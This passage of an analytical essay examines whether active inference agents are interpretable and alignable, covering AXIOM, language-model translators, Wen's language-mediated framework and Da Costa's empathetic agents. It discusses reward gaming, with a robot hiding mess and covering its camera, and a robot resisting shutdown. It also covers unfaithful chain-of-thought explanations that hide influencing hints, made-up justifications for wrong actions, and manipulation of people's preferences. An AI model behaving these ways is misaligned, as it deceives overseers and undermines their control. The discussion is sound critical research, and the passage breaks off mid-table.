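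Friston and colleagues concede that a model can also become harder to interpret when it is converted into a set of transitions between discrete states. Many scientific models have parameters with a physical meaning, such as a decay rate, and the conversion can remove that meaning. The researchers suggest converting the learned model back afterwards, but they don't demonstrate this. They also don't report asking anyone outside the team to work out what a learned state stands for.

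### Objects with named features

*AXIOM* offers the strongest case for readability in a learned model because its designers named some of the variables themselves. The agent treats each frame of a game as a collection of objects and describes every object by ten numbers: two for position, three for colour, two for velocity, two for shape, and one for how long the object has gone unseen. The designers fixed these features, and the agent can't change what they mean, but everything else in the model grows with experience.

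| Part of the model | Where it comes from | Upper limit | How a person can name it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of each object | Written by the designers | 10 | The names come with the design |
| Types of object | Learned | 32 | By looking at the colour and shape of its members |
| Patterns of motion | Learned | 500 | By watching the movement, such as "ball in free flight" |
| Clusters of interactions | Learned | 5,000 | By plotting where they occur and what reward follows |

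The agent adds a new type or cluster whenever none of the existing ones explains an observation well enough. It compares the probability density that the best existing cluster gives the observation with α times the density that an empty cluster gives it, where α is a number the designers set. Suppose an empty cluster gives a new object a density of 0.01 and the best existing type gives it 0.0005. If α is 0.1, the threshold is 0.001 and the agent creates a new type. If α is 0.01, the threshold is 0.0001 and the object joins the existing type. The designers' choice of α therefore partly decides how many kinds of thing the agent distinguishes, even though no one chooses the kinds themselves.

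Every 500 frames, the agent also tries merging pairs of interaction clusters. It keeps a merger if the simpler model predicts the next reward and the next pattern of motion at least as well. These mergers let it generalise from several separate misses to the rule that letting the ball reach the bottom of the screen brings a penalty. The same kind of merging removed the dirt under the sofa, and it can remove any distinction that affects neither reward nor motion, even one that a person cares about.

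The finished models have between 0.3 and 1.6 million parameters, compared with 420 million for DreamerV3, one of the neural network agents in the comparison. A single interaction cluster is easy enough to read as a rule, such as "when an object of this type is here, moving this fast, with an object of that type just below it, expect this pattern of motion and this reward". But a model can have up to 5,000 clusters, and reading them all at a minute each would take more than 83 hours for one simple game. Explaining a particular move is also laborious. With the published settings, the agent samples 512 plans, runs each three times over 32 steps and acts on the best, so each move depends on about 49,000 predicted steps.

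The evidence for interpretability in the paper's main text is a set of plots from a game called Impact. One shows the agent's predicted path for each object, in that object's colour. Another shows where the agent expects reward and punishment, with a cluster of punishment at the bottom of the screen, where the player misses the ball. These plots are easy to understand, and equivalent ones would be hard to get from DreamerV3. But the researchers chose the game and drew the plots, and the main text doesn't test whether other people can use them to predict what the agent will do.

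A better test came when the researchers changed the objects' colours halfway through a game. The agent took the recoloured objects for new types and had to learn their behaviour again. Because the researchers knew which features held colour and which held shape, they could tell the agent to identify objects by shape alone and match them to the old types. Its performance recovered. Readability clearly helped them repair the agent, and more directly than in the car-following model, where the researchers changed several things at once. But they knew in advance what had gone wrong, and they relied on features the designers had written by hand.

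The agent's goal is less explicit than the cleaning robot's because *AXIOM* has no table of preferred outcomes. The agent adds up the reward it predicts over the next 32 steps, plus 0.1 times the information it expects to gain, and discounts each later step by a further 1%. This formula is easy to read, but it includes neither the ball nor the paddle. The agent's goal in a given game depends on which situations it has learned to associate with reward, so an auditor has to look for the goal in the agent's beliefs. If the game's reward signal were faulty, the agent's goal would be faulty too, even though its model would predict the signal correctly.

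According to the paper's statement of limitations, people engineered the core assumptions instead of having the agent discover them. The researchers want future versions to infer such assumptions from data, so that the method can handle games like Minecraft. That would make the agent more general, but it would also remove the part of the design that gives its variables reliable names. VERSES has since stopped its AI research, so it won't be the one to find out whether the names would still be reliable.

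### The comparison with neural networks now

The case for active inference relies on a contrast with neural networks that nobody can read, but that contrast was sharper when proponents first drew it. One line of work suggests that any capable agent must contain a model of the world that other people can recover. *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) studies agents that fully observe their environment and pursue multi-step goals. It shows that if an agent's chance of success is at least a fixed fraction of the best possible for every goal in a sufficiently rich set, the agent must contain a good estimate of the environment's transition probabilities.

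*Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, 2026), a post on Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning blog, describes this result and extends it to agents that see only part of their environment and act partly at random. The extended version requires a good average score instead of a minimum score on every goal.

The argument treats decisions as bets. Suppose a robot sees no mess in two situations. In the first, it earlier saw a child come in with muddy boots, and the next reading will show mess with probability 0.8. In the second, nobody has come in, and the probability is 0.2. A robot that remembers the difference bets on mess only in the first situation and wins 80% of the time. A robot that has forgotten must bet the same way in both and wins 50% of the time on average. If a robot wins on average only 3 percentage points less often than the best bettor,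 it can be confusing the two situations at most about a tenth of the time. Its memory must therefore keep the difference, whether or not anyone designed it to.

An auditor can also use bets to find a particular number. The auditor could ask an opaque but capable cleaning robot to bet on whether cleaning will work more than k times in 100 attempts. A good bettor switches from yes to no when k reaches about 90, so the auditor learns the 0.9 in the cleaning robot's B without inspecting the robot's internals.

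The result covers only what the tests require, and Nayebi notes that an agent can succeed at one-step goals without any model, as a thermostat does. Different hidden dynamics can also produce the same observable behaviour, so even a very capable agent may not know the true rules. For the same reason, the robot's states could not be named from data. This limit applies equally to a neural network and a learned active inference model. In both cases, the auditor can recover predictions about what will be observed but cannot be sure that a hidden state means "clean".

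Wilson and colleagues call a hidden variable "monosemantic" if it stands for a single concept, a word they take from research on neural networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately. He disputes the standard view that a single neuron mixes unrelated concepts. Anthropic's researchers separately found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026).

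If these findings hold for other models, learned active inference models have a narrower advantage than proponents have suggested. A researcher names a neuron by looking at what activates it, much as one names a cluster in *AXIOM* by plotting where it occurs. The neural network's parts may be easier to name than the 6,000 lowest-level states of the digit model, most of which stand for patches of a picture. However, Cammarata's figure comes from a single language model, and one neuron in ten there still has no main function.

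Active inference keeps an advantage in mechanistic transparency. Knowing that a neuron responds to mud doesn't tell an auditor whether its activation represents a belief that mud is present, a prediction of mud or a preference for avoiding it. Learned versions built from tables and clusters store beliefs, predictions and preferences in different places, so the auditor knows which kind each number is.

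This matters most for goals. Nayebi's tests give the agent a goal and measure how well it pursues it, which shows what the agent can predict but little about what it would pursue if left alone. An auditor can read the hand-written cleaning robot's goals in C, but can do the same for a learned agent with a written C only if somebody knows what its states track. If C gives state 14 a preference of 0.9, the owner learns very little until someone finds out what state 14 is. Even an entry that looks clear may not be enough, since the robot that swept the mess under the sofa had one.

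## Does a language model that speaks for the agent keep it explainable?

Most people who share a house or a road with an agent can't read a table of probabilities, and a learned agent may have thousands of states that nobody has named. A large language model could help, because it can turn almost anything into fluent sentences. Researchers have proposed that it translate an active inference agent's beliefs into sentences, write the agent's model from a person's request, or hold the beliefs and preferences itself, as text.

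### Translating the agent's beliefs

Albarracin and colleagues proposed a language model as the translator at the front end of their three-level model of self-report, so that in effect "the agent would be talking to itself". In the same passage they call language models "black box systems". Their design therefore puts an opaque component between the user and the part of the system that an auditor can read.

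Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026), in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, paired language models with an active inference agent that tracked German electricity demand hour by hour and adjusted generation. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a version of Gemini each wrote one sentence to explain an action. Because the agent stores its belief about demand explicitly, the researchers could compare the sentences with that belief. In ordinary conditions, the explanations scored 72.2% on a combined measure of quality, averaged over GPT-4o and Claude because the Gemini figure was missing.

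They then gave each language model 20 cases in which the agent had moved generation the wrong way, although its own planner rated an action in the opposite direction as better. GPT-4o and Claude justified the action in 16 cases each and Gemini in 19, typically as a way to save money or smooth out demand. The demand figures in these justifications were correct, so checking them would not have exposed the problem.

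The rates are rough because Raval and colleagues did not record how they chose the cases, settled on their definition of a wrong action after the experiment, and used a prompt that asked why the agent had acted, which presupposes a good reason. The prompt's contents are more informative. It gave the language models the agent's beliefs, the latest reading, the forecast and the action, but not the expected free energies, which are the scores behind the choice.

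For example, at precision 1, the cleaning robot does nothing 17% of the time in a dirty room. It does so because a random draw sometimes picks doing nothing even though that option scored worse. A translator that receives only the belief and the action has to guess the reason. "To save electricity" would sound sensible, but the robot's model doesn't include electricity.

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that fits a decision tree to an agent's observed choices and prompts a language model to explain the tree. The method works for any agent, including an opaque neural network, but the tree only imitates the agent's behaviour. The lenient and strict robots made the same choices for different reasons, so they would produce the same tree and the same explanation. An active inference agent doesn't need the tree, because a designer can pass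 its stored scores directly to the language model.

### Writing the model from a request

*Method and system for specifying an active inference based agent*, a VERSES patent (Petersen, Heins and colleagues, 2025), covers the reverse translation, from a person's words to a model. A user describes things in ordinary language, and a language model, or other software that can do the same job, converts the description into entries in a knowledge graph, a network of things and the relations between them. Each entry also has a vector (a list of numbers). Separate software then scores the available policies by expected free energy, using a model built on those entries.

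When VERSES (2025) announced the patent, its chief technology officer said that natural language would let businesses design agents that are "both powerful and accessible". Neither the patent nor the announcement reports how often the translation is right.

In this role the language model finishes its work before the agent acts. The agent's decisions come from the written model, so an auditor can read that model in advance without relying on the language model's explanations. The weak point is that a request like "Keep the room clean and don't break anything" contains no numbers, so the language model has to supply them. The robot was careful when C gave a broken vase a value of 0.001, and careless when C gave it 0.05, the same as leftover mess. Both versions of C are reasonable readings of the request. The request also leaves open whether "clean" refers to the room or to the camera picture,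 and that choice determined whether the robot covered its lens.

Customers who need this system because they can't read C also can't tell which version they got. The patent lets a user read and change entries in ordinary language, but reading them that way relies on the translator again. It would be safer to calculate what the finished model will do and show the customer the result, such as "with these settings, expect a broken vase once in twenty cleanings".

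### Keeping the beliefs and preferences as text

*A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025) goes furthest. Wen, a researcher at IBM, concedes that in complex environments the numerical arrays are hard to interpret and the preferences in them are no more transparent than neural network weights. Proponents seldom concede this. Wen proposes writing all four arrays as sentences and having a language model reason with them. The paper's examples come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of grid puzzles, but the scheme can also be applied to the cleaning robot.

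| Array | Wen's replacement | A version for the cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| A | Hypotheses about what each state looks like | "A clean room nearly always gives a picture without mess." |
| B | Accounts of what each action changes | "Cleaning usually leaves the room clean." |
| C | Statements of value | "Keep the room clean without breaking anything." |
| D | Starting assumptions | "This room is usually dirty." |

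Beliefs and preferences remain separate, so an owner can read what the robot is supposed to want without also reading what it thinks is true. Preferences written as text can also cover more than preferences written as numbers. "Without breaking anything" applies to a vase that nobody thought to list, whereas the hand-built robot could be careful only about outcomes in its model.

The language model's words are less precise than the agent's probabilities. Suppose the camera errs one time in twenty and reports no mess. If "usually dirty" means two times in three, the probability of dirt falls to 0.10 and doing nothing scores slightly better than cleaning. If it means nineteen times in twenty, the probability is 0.50 and cleaning scores much better. Two people could therefore agree with the same sentence and expect opposite actions.

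In each cycle, Wen's agent takes in an observation and assesses its free energy in two ways. One weighs complexity against accuracy, and the other weighs the gap between the agent's belief and the ideal belief against the evidence for its model. The agent then ranks its possible plans in two ways, by information gain and preferred outcomes, and by risk and ambiguity. The language model makes these comparisons in words and repeats them until the two methods agree, which Wen regards as a form of self-verification.

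When the two formulas for a plan are calculated numerically, they agree by algebra. They would still agree if the robot had the wrong error rate for its camera, so comparing them can catch a mistake in the reasoning but not a false belief. In Wen's version, one language model produces both readings and continues until they match. Their final agreement is therefore weak evidence of sound reasoning, although an early disagreement might be worth recording.

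*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a working system with a similar design. Its forecasting agent keeps a probability and written summaries of the evidence, and a language model rewrites both at each step. The paper states that this is not Bayesian inference "in any technical sense", because nothing computes a likelihood or a posterior. Wen's agent would not be doing Bayesian inference either, unless some other part of it did the calculation. Without such a part, its prompts would mention free energy, but nothing would guarantee that the agent minimised it.

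Wen also relies on resource limits. An agent that has spent 15 minutes and a million tokens (units of text) on a puzzle should move on. Easy situations should need no deliberation, and familiar ones should trigger habits. The abstract lists this as a safety mechanism, but the body mostly describes it as behaviour that Wen expects to emerge as the system evolves. A token budget would stop runaway computation but do little about the robot that jammed its off switch, which only needed to look three days ahead.

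The agents are nested inside one another. Each has a Markov blanket, a statistical boundary that lets the agent and its surroundings influence each other only through observations and actions. People set the outermost preferences, which pass down from agent to agent, while reports of prediction errors pass up. An agent can carry out a task itself, delegate it to an agent it has worked with, or advertise for a new one. Wen argues that an error in a lower agent can't spread without approval from above, and that several agents can verify a critical decision.

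Both safeguards depend on the upper agents spotting the error, and a lower agent's report is part of what they observe. If the lower agent wrongly but confidently reports that a room is clean, the upper agents may approve the report without really checking it. Parallel checks also help less when every checker runs on the same language model. Three checkers that each err one time in ten, independently, produce a wrong majority 2.8% of the time, but this rises to 10% if they all make the same mistakes.

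When prediction errors persist, a high-level agent creates new agents with different beliefs and preferences. Wen would put fixed safety constraints in the prompts, but the system can rewrite all the agents' other preferences. Wen expects some agents to develop ways of preserving themselves, and relies on a rule that they must state such goals in ordinary language as extensions of their core preferences. That safeguard works only if the stated goals are the ones that guide the agents' behavior.

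Nobody has run this architecture. Wen calls the work "conceptual" and its predictions hypothetical. He proposes testing it on ARC with three added measures: how agents respond to correction mid-task, how far their preferences drift, and how human-like their reasoning looks. The first two would be informative, but the third would favor reasoning that reads well, as the German grid agent's explanations already did.

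### How often stated reasons include the real cause

Wen admits that research on the inner workings of language models challenges the assumption that language brings transparency. Researchers have also directly tested whether the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer reflects how they reached the answer. They plant a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably influenced it, and a faithful account should mention the hint.

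Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 models with downloadable weights 498 multiple-choice questions with hints, such as a Stanford professor's opinion or a claim that the model had chosen this answer before. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer. A language model acting as judge found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. A second method, which combined keywords with a panel of three other judges, gave 82.6% for the same cases, so the result depends a good deal on how the reasoning is graded. Models acknowledged the hint least often (35.5%) when it was their supposed earlier answer.

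The final answer reveals less than the reasoning. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for words connected with the hint in 10,506 similar cases. They appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both the reasoning and the answer in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. The search is crude, because words like "source" and "pattern" can appear for other reasons. Still, a user who sees only the answer would usually miss the hint. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) found something similar with medical questions. Three commercial models gave the answer a misleading hint suggested in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its cases, and ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

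Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can omit a hint and still be faithful in what it does include, because any short account of a large computation has to leave things out. They took reasoning that had failed the hint test and replaced it with three dots. In many settings this changed the answer more than 20% of the time, and in one setting 60%, so the text had some influence on the answer. They also found that one small model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor hint at least once in 16 attempts. More attempts barely raised the chance of mentioning hints hidden in formatting or metadata.

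Their distinction between incomplete and false explanations is sound, but an auditor normally gets only one explanation. If only 16 of 128 sampled explanations mention the hint, their formula gives about a 90% chance that at least one of 16 attempts will mention it. An auditor who read just one would miss the hint seven times out of eight.

Studies of belief and action come closer to what Wen proposes. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, find a key, a door and a goal on a grid. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. Typically the favoured move stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions the model explicitly committed to a move in its written reasoning, and in all but one of these its preference had already settled, typically 523 tokens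 earlier. In three examples the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway.

The same experiments partly support Wen. When Okcu and colleagues transplanted reasoning from one decision into another, the model's forced move followed the transplanted text. Written beliefs can therefore steer a language model, though other things may steer it too. Okcu and colleagues' figures for how far actions departed from beliefs are less reliable, because the values they inferred for the model predicted only 45% of its moves, compared with 25% for guessing among four options.

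Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, propose a way to test whether a model's actions match its stated beliefs without access to its internals. Suppose a robot says that dirt is 50% likely in each of 100 rooms and cleans half of them. If 40 of the 50 rooms it cleans are dirty, but only 10 of the 50 it leaves are, its actions contain information that its stated belief lacks. They applied this idea to medical diagnosis and found such discrepancies, though these were small for the strongest models. This is encouraging because most of these studies used models that are older or smaller than today's best.

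The preferences a model states also depend on how researchers ask for them. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared the values that models endorse in the abstract with their choices in concrete scenarios. The two agreed more closely when models could express no preference in the abstract questions. When models could do the same in the scenarios, the agreement disappeared or even reversed for many of them.

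These results are most serious for the role Wen gives the language model. In the hand-built robot, C is the only source of goals, so anyone can calculate the effect of editing it. In Wen's agent, the sentence in C and everything the language model learned in training both influence behaviour, and no separate record shows which had more influence. A direct test would be to change one sentence in C, predict the new behaviour and check whether it follows, then repeat this with sentences that should make no difference. The results are less serious for the translator, because it doesn't make the decision, although the grid experiment shows that it can still produce a made-up justification. They matter least for the software that writes a model from a request, since its explanations don't affect the agent's choices.

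### Checking a sentence against the model

Proponents of the translator can reasonably reply to this evidence that a wrong sentence is detectable when an explicit model made the decision. Suppose the robot sees no mess but cleans anyway, and the translator offers several reasons.

| Reason offered for cleaning | Stored record | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| The room was probably dirty | Probability of dirt: 0.32 | False |
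| The room might still have been dirty | Probability of dirt: 0.32 | True, but omits the starting belief of 0.9 that kept it so high |
| Cleaning scored better | 0.207 against 0.409 | True, but omits the random draw, which favoured cleaning only 55% to 45% |
| Guests were coming | No such state in the model | Cannot be the reason |

The language model's explanation of a choice can be checked only if the agent saves its beliefs, policy scores, precision and the outcome of the random draw when it chooses. Somebody must also define words such as "probably" numerically. Ordinary software should compare the explanation with the saved record, because a second language model could repeat the first one's mistake. This requires the language model to link each claim to a particular entry in the record, and the software to mark any claim without a link as unsupported.

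Checking for omissions takes more work. The software has to change the quantities an explanation cites and recompute the choice. If the translator says that the robot cleaned because the room is usually dirty, lowering the entry in D to 0.6 should make doing nothing score better, and it does. The software should then vary the entries the explanation left out and report any that would also have reversed the choice. This is easy for two states and two actions, where fixed sentence patterns could replace the language model. A learned agent like the one in *AXIOM* would have far too many of these entries for one sentence, so someone would have to decide which ones a user needs to know about.

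The comparison also does not catch mistakes in the labels. If the robot's "clean" state only means that no mess is visible, the sentence "the room was clean" will match the record even when there is dirt under the sofa. A check of the translator therefore has to include some cases where a person compares the sentence with the room.

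## Can an agent be aligned by learning what people expect and prefer?

A designer who fills in C, by hand or with a language model's help, has to supply numbers that the owner never gave. The agent could instead learn what the owner wants by watching and asking. In *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, Da Costa and colleagues give the most developed proposal of this kind in the active inference literature. They suggest that an agent should learn a model of the people around it, including their preferences, and then act to satisfy those preferences. They contrast this with putting safeguards around a system's behaviour.

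### Alignment as evidence under another person's model

Because active inference writes goals as predictions, Da Costa and colleagues say that "expectations are preferences". If people work this way too, anyone who learned a person's model would know what that person wants. Da Costa and colleagues define a person's well-being at time t from the probability that the person's model gives to the data d that the person has at that time:

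well-being(t) = log P(d) = −harm(t)

Harm is therefore the same as surprise, measured in nats. Well-being is zero for an experience the person predicted with certainty and negative for any other. An agent is aligned with someone when it has high evidence under that person's model. An assistant that completes a task as the user intended would score well, and one that does something unexpected and harmful would score badly.

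Da Costa and colleagues call this definition of well-being "fairly established" in active inference and cite four earlier papers, including *A computational neuroscience perspective on subjective wellbeing within the active inference framework* (Smith, Varshney and colleagues, 2022). They add that equations based on the definition reproduce known patterns in groups of organisms under stress. This gives some support for using it to measure stress, but it doesn't show that log evidence measures how well a person's life is going.

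To use the definition, an agent has to be "empathetic", which here means only that it has beliefs about another's mental state. It would observe what a person does, assume that the person minimises expected free energy or some other objective, and infer the model that explains the behaviour. Computational psychiatrists already do something similar when they fit several models to a patient's choices and keep the one that explains them best. *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior* (2015) does this with volunteers' snack choices, estimating which snacks each person preferred and how consistently they chose. The ambiguity term would also give an empathetic agent a reason to ask people questions.

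Da Costa and colleagues state that the ability to represent other agents with different models "remains to be developed", and they acknowledge two weaknesses in the idea. First, a rock at rest conforms to a person's model of the world without being helpful. Someone who is 99.9% sure that a rock will stay where it is suffers only 0.001 nats of surprise when it does, whereas a friend who arrives with unexpected flowers causes much more. Second, empathy alone does not guarantee benevolence, because a good model of a person also helps a competitor manipulate or deceive them. Even a benevolent agent might tell white lies.

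### Asimov's laws as free energy

To get from alignment to actual help, Da Costa and colleagues sketch a version of the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950). The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. The Second requires it to obey people unless that conflicts with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. Asimov used the laws in stories about how simple rules fail, and Da Costa and colleagues offer them as an illustration, not a practical solution. Their First Law scores a course of action a, given the data so far, as

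G(a) = KL[P(FE | a, d) || P(FE | d)] + E[−log P(o | FE, d)]

This is again risk plus ambiguity, but the only outcome it includes is FE, the harm to the person. P(FE | a, d) is the robot's forecast of that harm. P(FE | d) is its preferred distribution, which the designer sets so that low harm is more probable than high harm, for example by making the probability fall exponentially as harm rises.

The other two laws are supposed to emerge through learning. Da Costa and colleagues put the remaining variables back into the model with flat preferences, which favour no outcome, and let the robot learn preferences about them. They expect the robot to learn to obey because disobedience harms people, except where obeying would do more harm. It might also learn to protect itself, because a broken robot can't prevent harm. They have not simulated either step.

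Suppose, for illustration, that a person expects the robot to obey with probability 0.95. Obeying then causes 0.05 nats of harm and disobeying causes 3.00. If the preferred probability is proportional to exp(−harm) and the robot is certain of the consequences, each extra nat of harm makes an action's score one nat worse. The learned obedience therefore gives obeying a 2.94-nat advantage, and the robot will score refusal better whenever it judges that an order would do more harm than that in other ways.

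One such order is to switch itself off, which the cleaning robot also resisted once it planned far enough ahead. If this robot spares the person half a nat of harm a day, six days of work would spare them 3 nats, enough to make it refuse. Under the proposal, the robot would plan as far ahead as it thinks the person does, or as far as the most far-sighted person if there are several. Most people plan more than six days ahead. The robot can also lose its reason to obey, because after enough refusals the person may expect obedience only half the time, and then obeying and disobeying both cause 0.69 nats of harm.

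Da Costa and colleagues accept that such agents would do what makes people better off even when explicitly ordered not to. They suggest restricting what the agents can do until they understand people well enough. This is sensible, but the restriction would have to come from outside the formula, and somebody would have to decide when the agents understood people well enough.

With several people, the robot needs a preferred distribution over everyone's harm. One option is to treat each person's well-being equally and independently, though Da Costa and colleagues call the choice "a complex ethical and societal question". Weighting everyone's nats equally favours people with firm expectations. Suppose one member of a household is 99% sure that breakfast will be on time and another is only 60% sure. A late breakfast is 4.60 nats more surprising than a punctual one for the first person and 0.41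 nats more surprising for the second. If the robot can serve only one of them on time, it keeps total surprise lower by serving the first every morning.

### A patient who expects pain

Suppose a patient has been in pain on eight days out of ten, and the patient's model now gives pain a probability of 0.8. By this definition, the patient is better off on a day of pain, with a well-being of ln 0.8 (−0.22 nats), than on a day of relief, with a well-being of ln 0.2 (−1.61 nats).

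The First Law robot would act on this. Suppose it can give a painkiller that lowers the chance of pain from 80% to 10%, and it can always tell whether the patient is in pain, so ambiguity is zero. In the first version below, the preferred probability is proportional to exp(−harm). The second version uses exp(−3 × harm), which gives more weight to preventing harm.

| | Give the painkiller | Withhold it |
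|---|---|---|
| Probability of pain | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Risk, first version | 1.146 | 0 |
| Probability of choice, first version | 24% | 76% |
| Risk, second version | 3.433 | 0.347 |
| Probability of choice, second version | 4% | 96% |

Making the robot care more about harm makes it more likely to withhold the drug, because it is measuring the wrong thing.

Proponents can reply that the relevant model describes the states a person prefers, not the ones the person is used to. *Prefrontal Computation as Active Inference* explains that a person must stay at around 37°C to exist, so a reading of 37°C is better evidence for the person's continued existence than a reading of −5°C. Da Costa and colleagues write that the model describes how things should ideally behave from the person's perspective. Under this interpretation, the patient's model might give relief a probability of 0.9 even if relief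 has been rare. Relief then has a well-being of −0.11 and pain −2.30, and the first version of the robot gives the painkiller 80% of the time.

This reply fixes the example, but because it separates the patient's preferences from the patient's forecasts, an observer has to find out which of the two it has learned. Da Costa and colleagues recommend choosing the model of another person that is most accurate and least complex given the available data. If the data are a diary that records pain on 80 days out of 100, the model that predicts it best gives pain a probability of 0.8. Body temperature is an easier case because physiology shows independently which temperatures keep people alive, whereas nothing comparable shows whether someone prefers living alone or has merely got used to it.

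*A Bayesian framework for happiness, health, and psychological well-being* (Mauro, 2026) also starts from active inference, but it treats well-being as staying within a range of viable states, not as a single quantity such as log evidence. It describes happiness as the experience that regulation is going better than expected without using too much energy. A patient who expects pain and gets relief could then be happy, even though log evidence would be higher if the expected pain had come. Mauro's theory has not been tested as a target for a machine, but an agent that maximised log evidence could reduce well-being in Mauro's sense, and an agent that maximised well-being in that sense could reduce log evidence.

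### What choices reveal about preferences

An observer could try to separate habits from preferences by watching what people do when they have a choice. Suppose the patient can take or refuse the pill, and refuses it about three times in four. If we again assume that the patient knows each day whether there is pain, at least two models explain this equally well.

| | Patient used to pain | Patient who mistrusts the pill |
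|---|---|---|
| Preferred probability of relief | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Believed probability of pain with the pill | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Believed probability of pain without it | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Risk of taking the pill | 1.146 | 1.191 |
| Risk of refusing it | 0 | 0.044 |
| Probability of refusing at precision 1 | 76% | 76% |

Like the lenient and strict cleaning robots, the two patients behave alike for different reasons. A helpful robot should leave the pill alone with the first patient and explain to the second what the pill does. More observations could tell the patients apart, because if a doctor convinced both that the pill works, only the second would start taking it.

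However, more observations are not always enough to identify a person's preferences. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who already knows what a person would do in every situation. It models the person as a reward function (what they want) and a planner (how they turn wants into behaviour, including their biases and mistakes). For any reward function, some planner produces the observed behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. Whatever the observer then does on the person's behalf, some reward function would make the regret at least half the worst possible.

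Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't rule out absurd ones. Da Costa and colleagues' proposal includes this preference, since model evidence penalises complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and planner together, and show that some absurd explanations are among the simplest in any reasonable programming language. One is that the person wants nothing and just follows fixed rules. Another is that the person wants to do exactly what they do, so nothing they do is a mistake. Reversing a sensible explanation also adds almost nothing to its length. For example, "dislikes pain and acts to avoid it" becomes "likes pain and always acts against that wish", which predicts the same behaviour.

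They argue less formally that the explanation people would consider reasonable is more complicated than these, because it has to include the details of human biases. To find it, an observer needs "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Observation alone cannot provide these assumptions.

Active inference makes one such assumption. If the observer assumes that people minimise expected free energy, it can rule out a planner that always works against the person's wishes. But where people depart from this assumption, the observer will misjudge their preferences. For example, someone who keeps forgetting a pill will seem not to want it much.

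The obvious alternative is to ask the patient, which would settle many cases in practice. But an answer is still behaviour that somebody has to interpret, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people judge their own values differently when the order of the questions changes. They also consider looking inside the person's decision process. In their example, Alice calls a bet at poker either because she wants money and trusts her strong cards, or because she wants Bob to win and takes his confidence as a sign that he will. Her choice is the same in both cases, but the algorithm behind it would use her cards in the first and Bob's behaviour in the second. Reading preferences from such an algorithm works only if its labels mean what they appear to mean, and a human brain has no labels. The owner of the hand-built cleaning robot has no equivalent of the robot's C, which anybody can inspect.

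A designer can still build in the assumption that people normally dislike pain, and few patients would object. But the robot's good behaviour towards the patient then depends on a value that somebody specified, and learning was meant to make specifying values unnecessary.

### Making people easier to predict

An agent can also raise the evidence for a person's model by changing the person's life to suit it. Suppose a person spends evenings in seven ways, one of which is staying at home, and their model learns how often each occurs by counting, starting from a count of one for each. Over 100 evenings spread as evenly as possible, the log evidence is about −203 nats. If a robot instead keeps the person at home every evening, it is about −21 nats. After that, the person gives another evening at home a probability of 0.94, and going out would cause harm in the technical sense.

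The distinction between preferences and habits helps here only if the preferences stay fixed. Da Costa and colleagues allow an agent to learn its preferences from its data. An agent that learned C by counting in a dirty room came to prefer mess, and a person who learned the same way would come to prefer evenings at home, though real people would probably get bored. Mauro draws on a model in which very low information gain feels unpleasant because it leaves people under-stimulated, but this part of the model is mostly theoretical. The robot would have less reason to confine anyone if someone added boredom to its measure of well-being.

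Armstrong and Mindermann show in an appendix how an agent trying to satisfy someone's preferences could end up overriding them. The agent can leave the person alone, or it can use manipulative advertising or worse to make them behave as if they wanted something easier to provide. It then assigns a small probability to the new wants being the person's true wants in the new situation.

For example, suppose the agent is 95% sure that the person's original preferences still apply. By those, the person's present life is worth 0.60 and a quieter life 0.59. There is a 5% chance that the preferences shown after the change are the true ones, and by those the quieter life is worth the maximum of 1. Changing the person has an expected value of 0.95 × 0.59 + 0.05 × 1, or about 0.611, so the agent does it. Giving the new preferences a low probability doesn't prevent the change when they are very easy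 to satisfy.

Armstrong and Mindermann define an override as putting people in a situation where their behaviour leads to high regret by their own reward function. Under this definition, a robot that talked its owner into something the owner would hate would be overriding them. But leaving a less than perfectly rational person alone also counts as an override, because a perfectly rational version of that person would do better. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism does not yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination". Log evidence doesn't capture them either, and one consequence is the empathetic robot that disobeys orders for a person's own good.

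### Predicting a partner and caring about the result

Nobody has built the full empathetic agent, but a simulation has tested one part of the idea. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma 100 times in a row. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

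Each agent scored an action as (1 − λ) times its own expected free energy plus λ times its partner's, where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Some agents also learned to predict their partner from the history of play.

| Pair of identical agents | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|
| λ = 0, no learning about the partner | 0% |
| λ = 0, learning about the partner | 0% |
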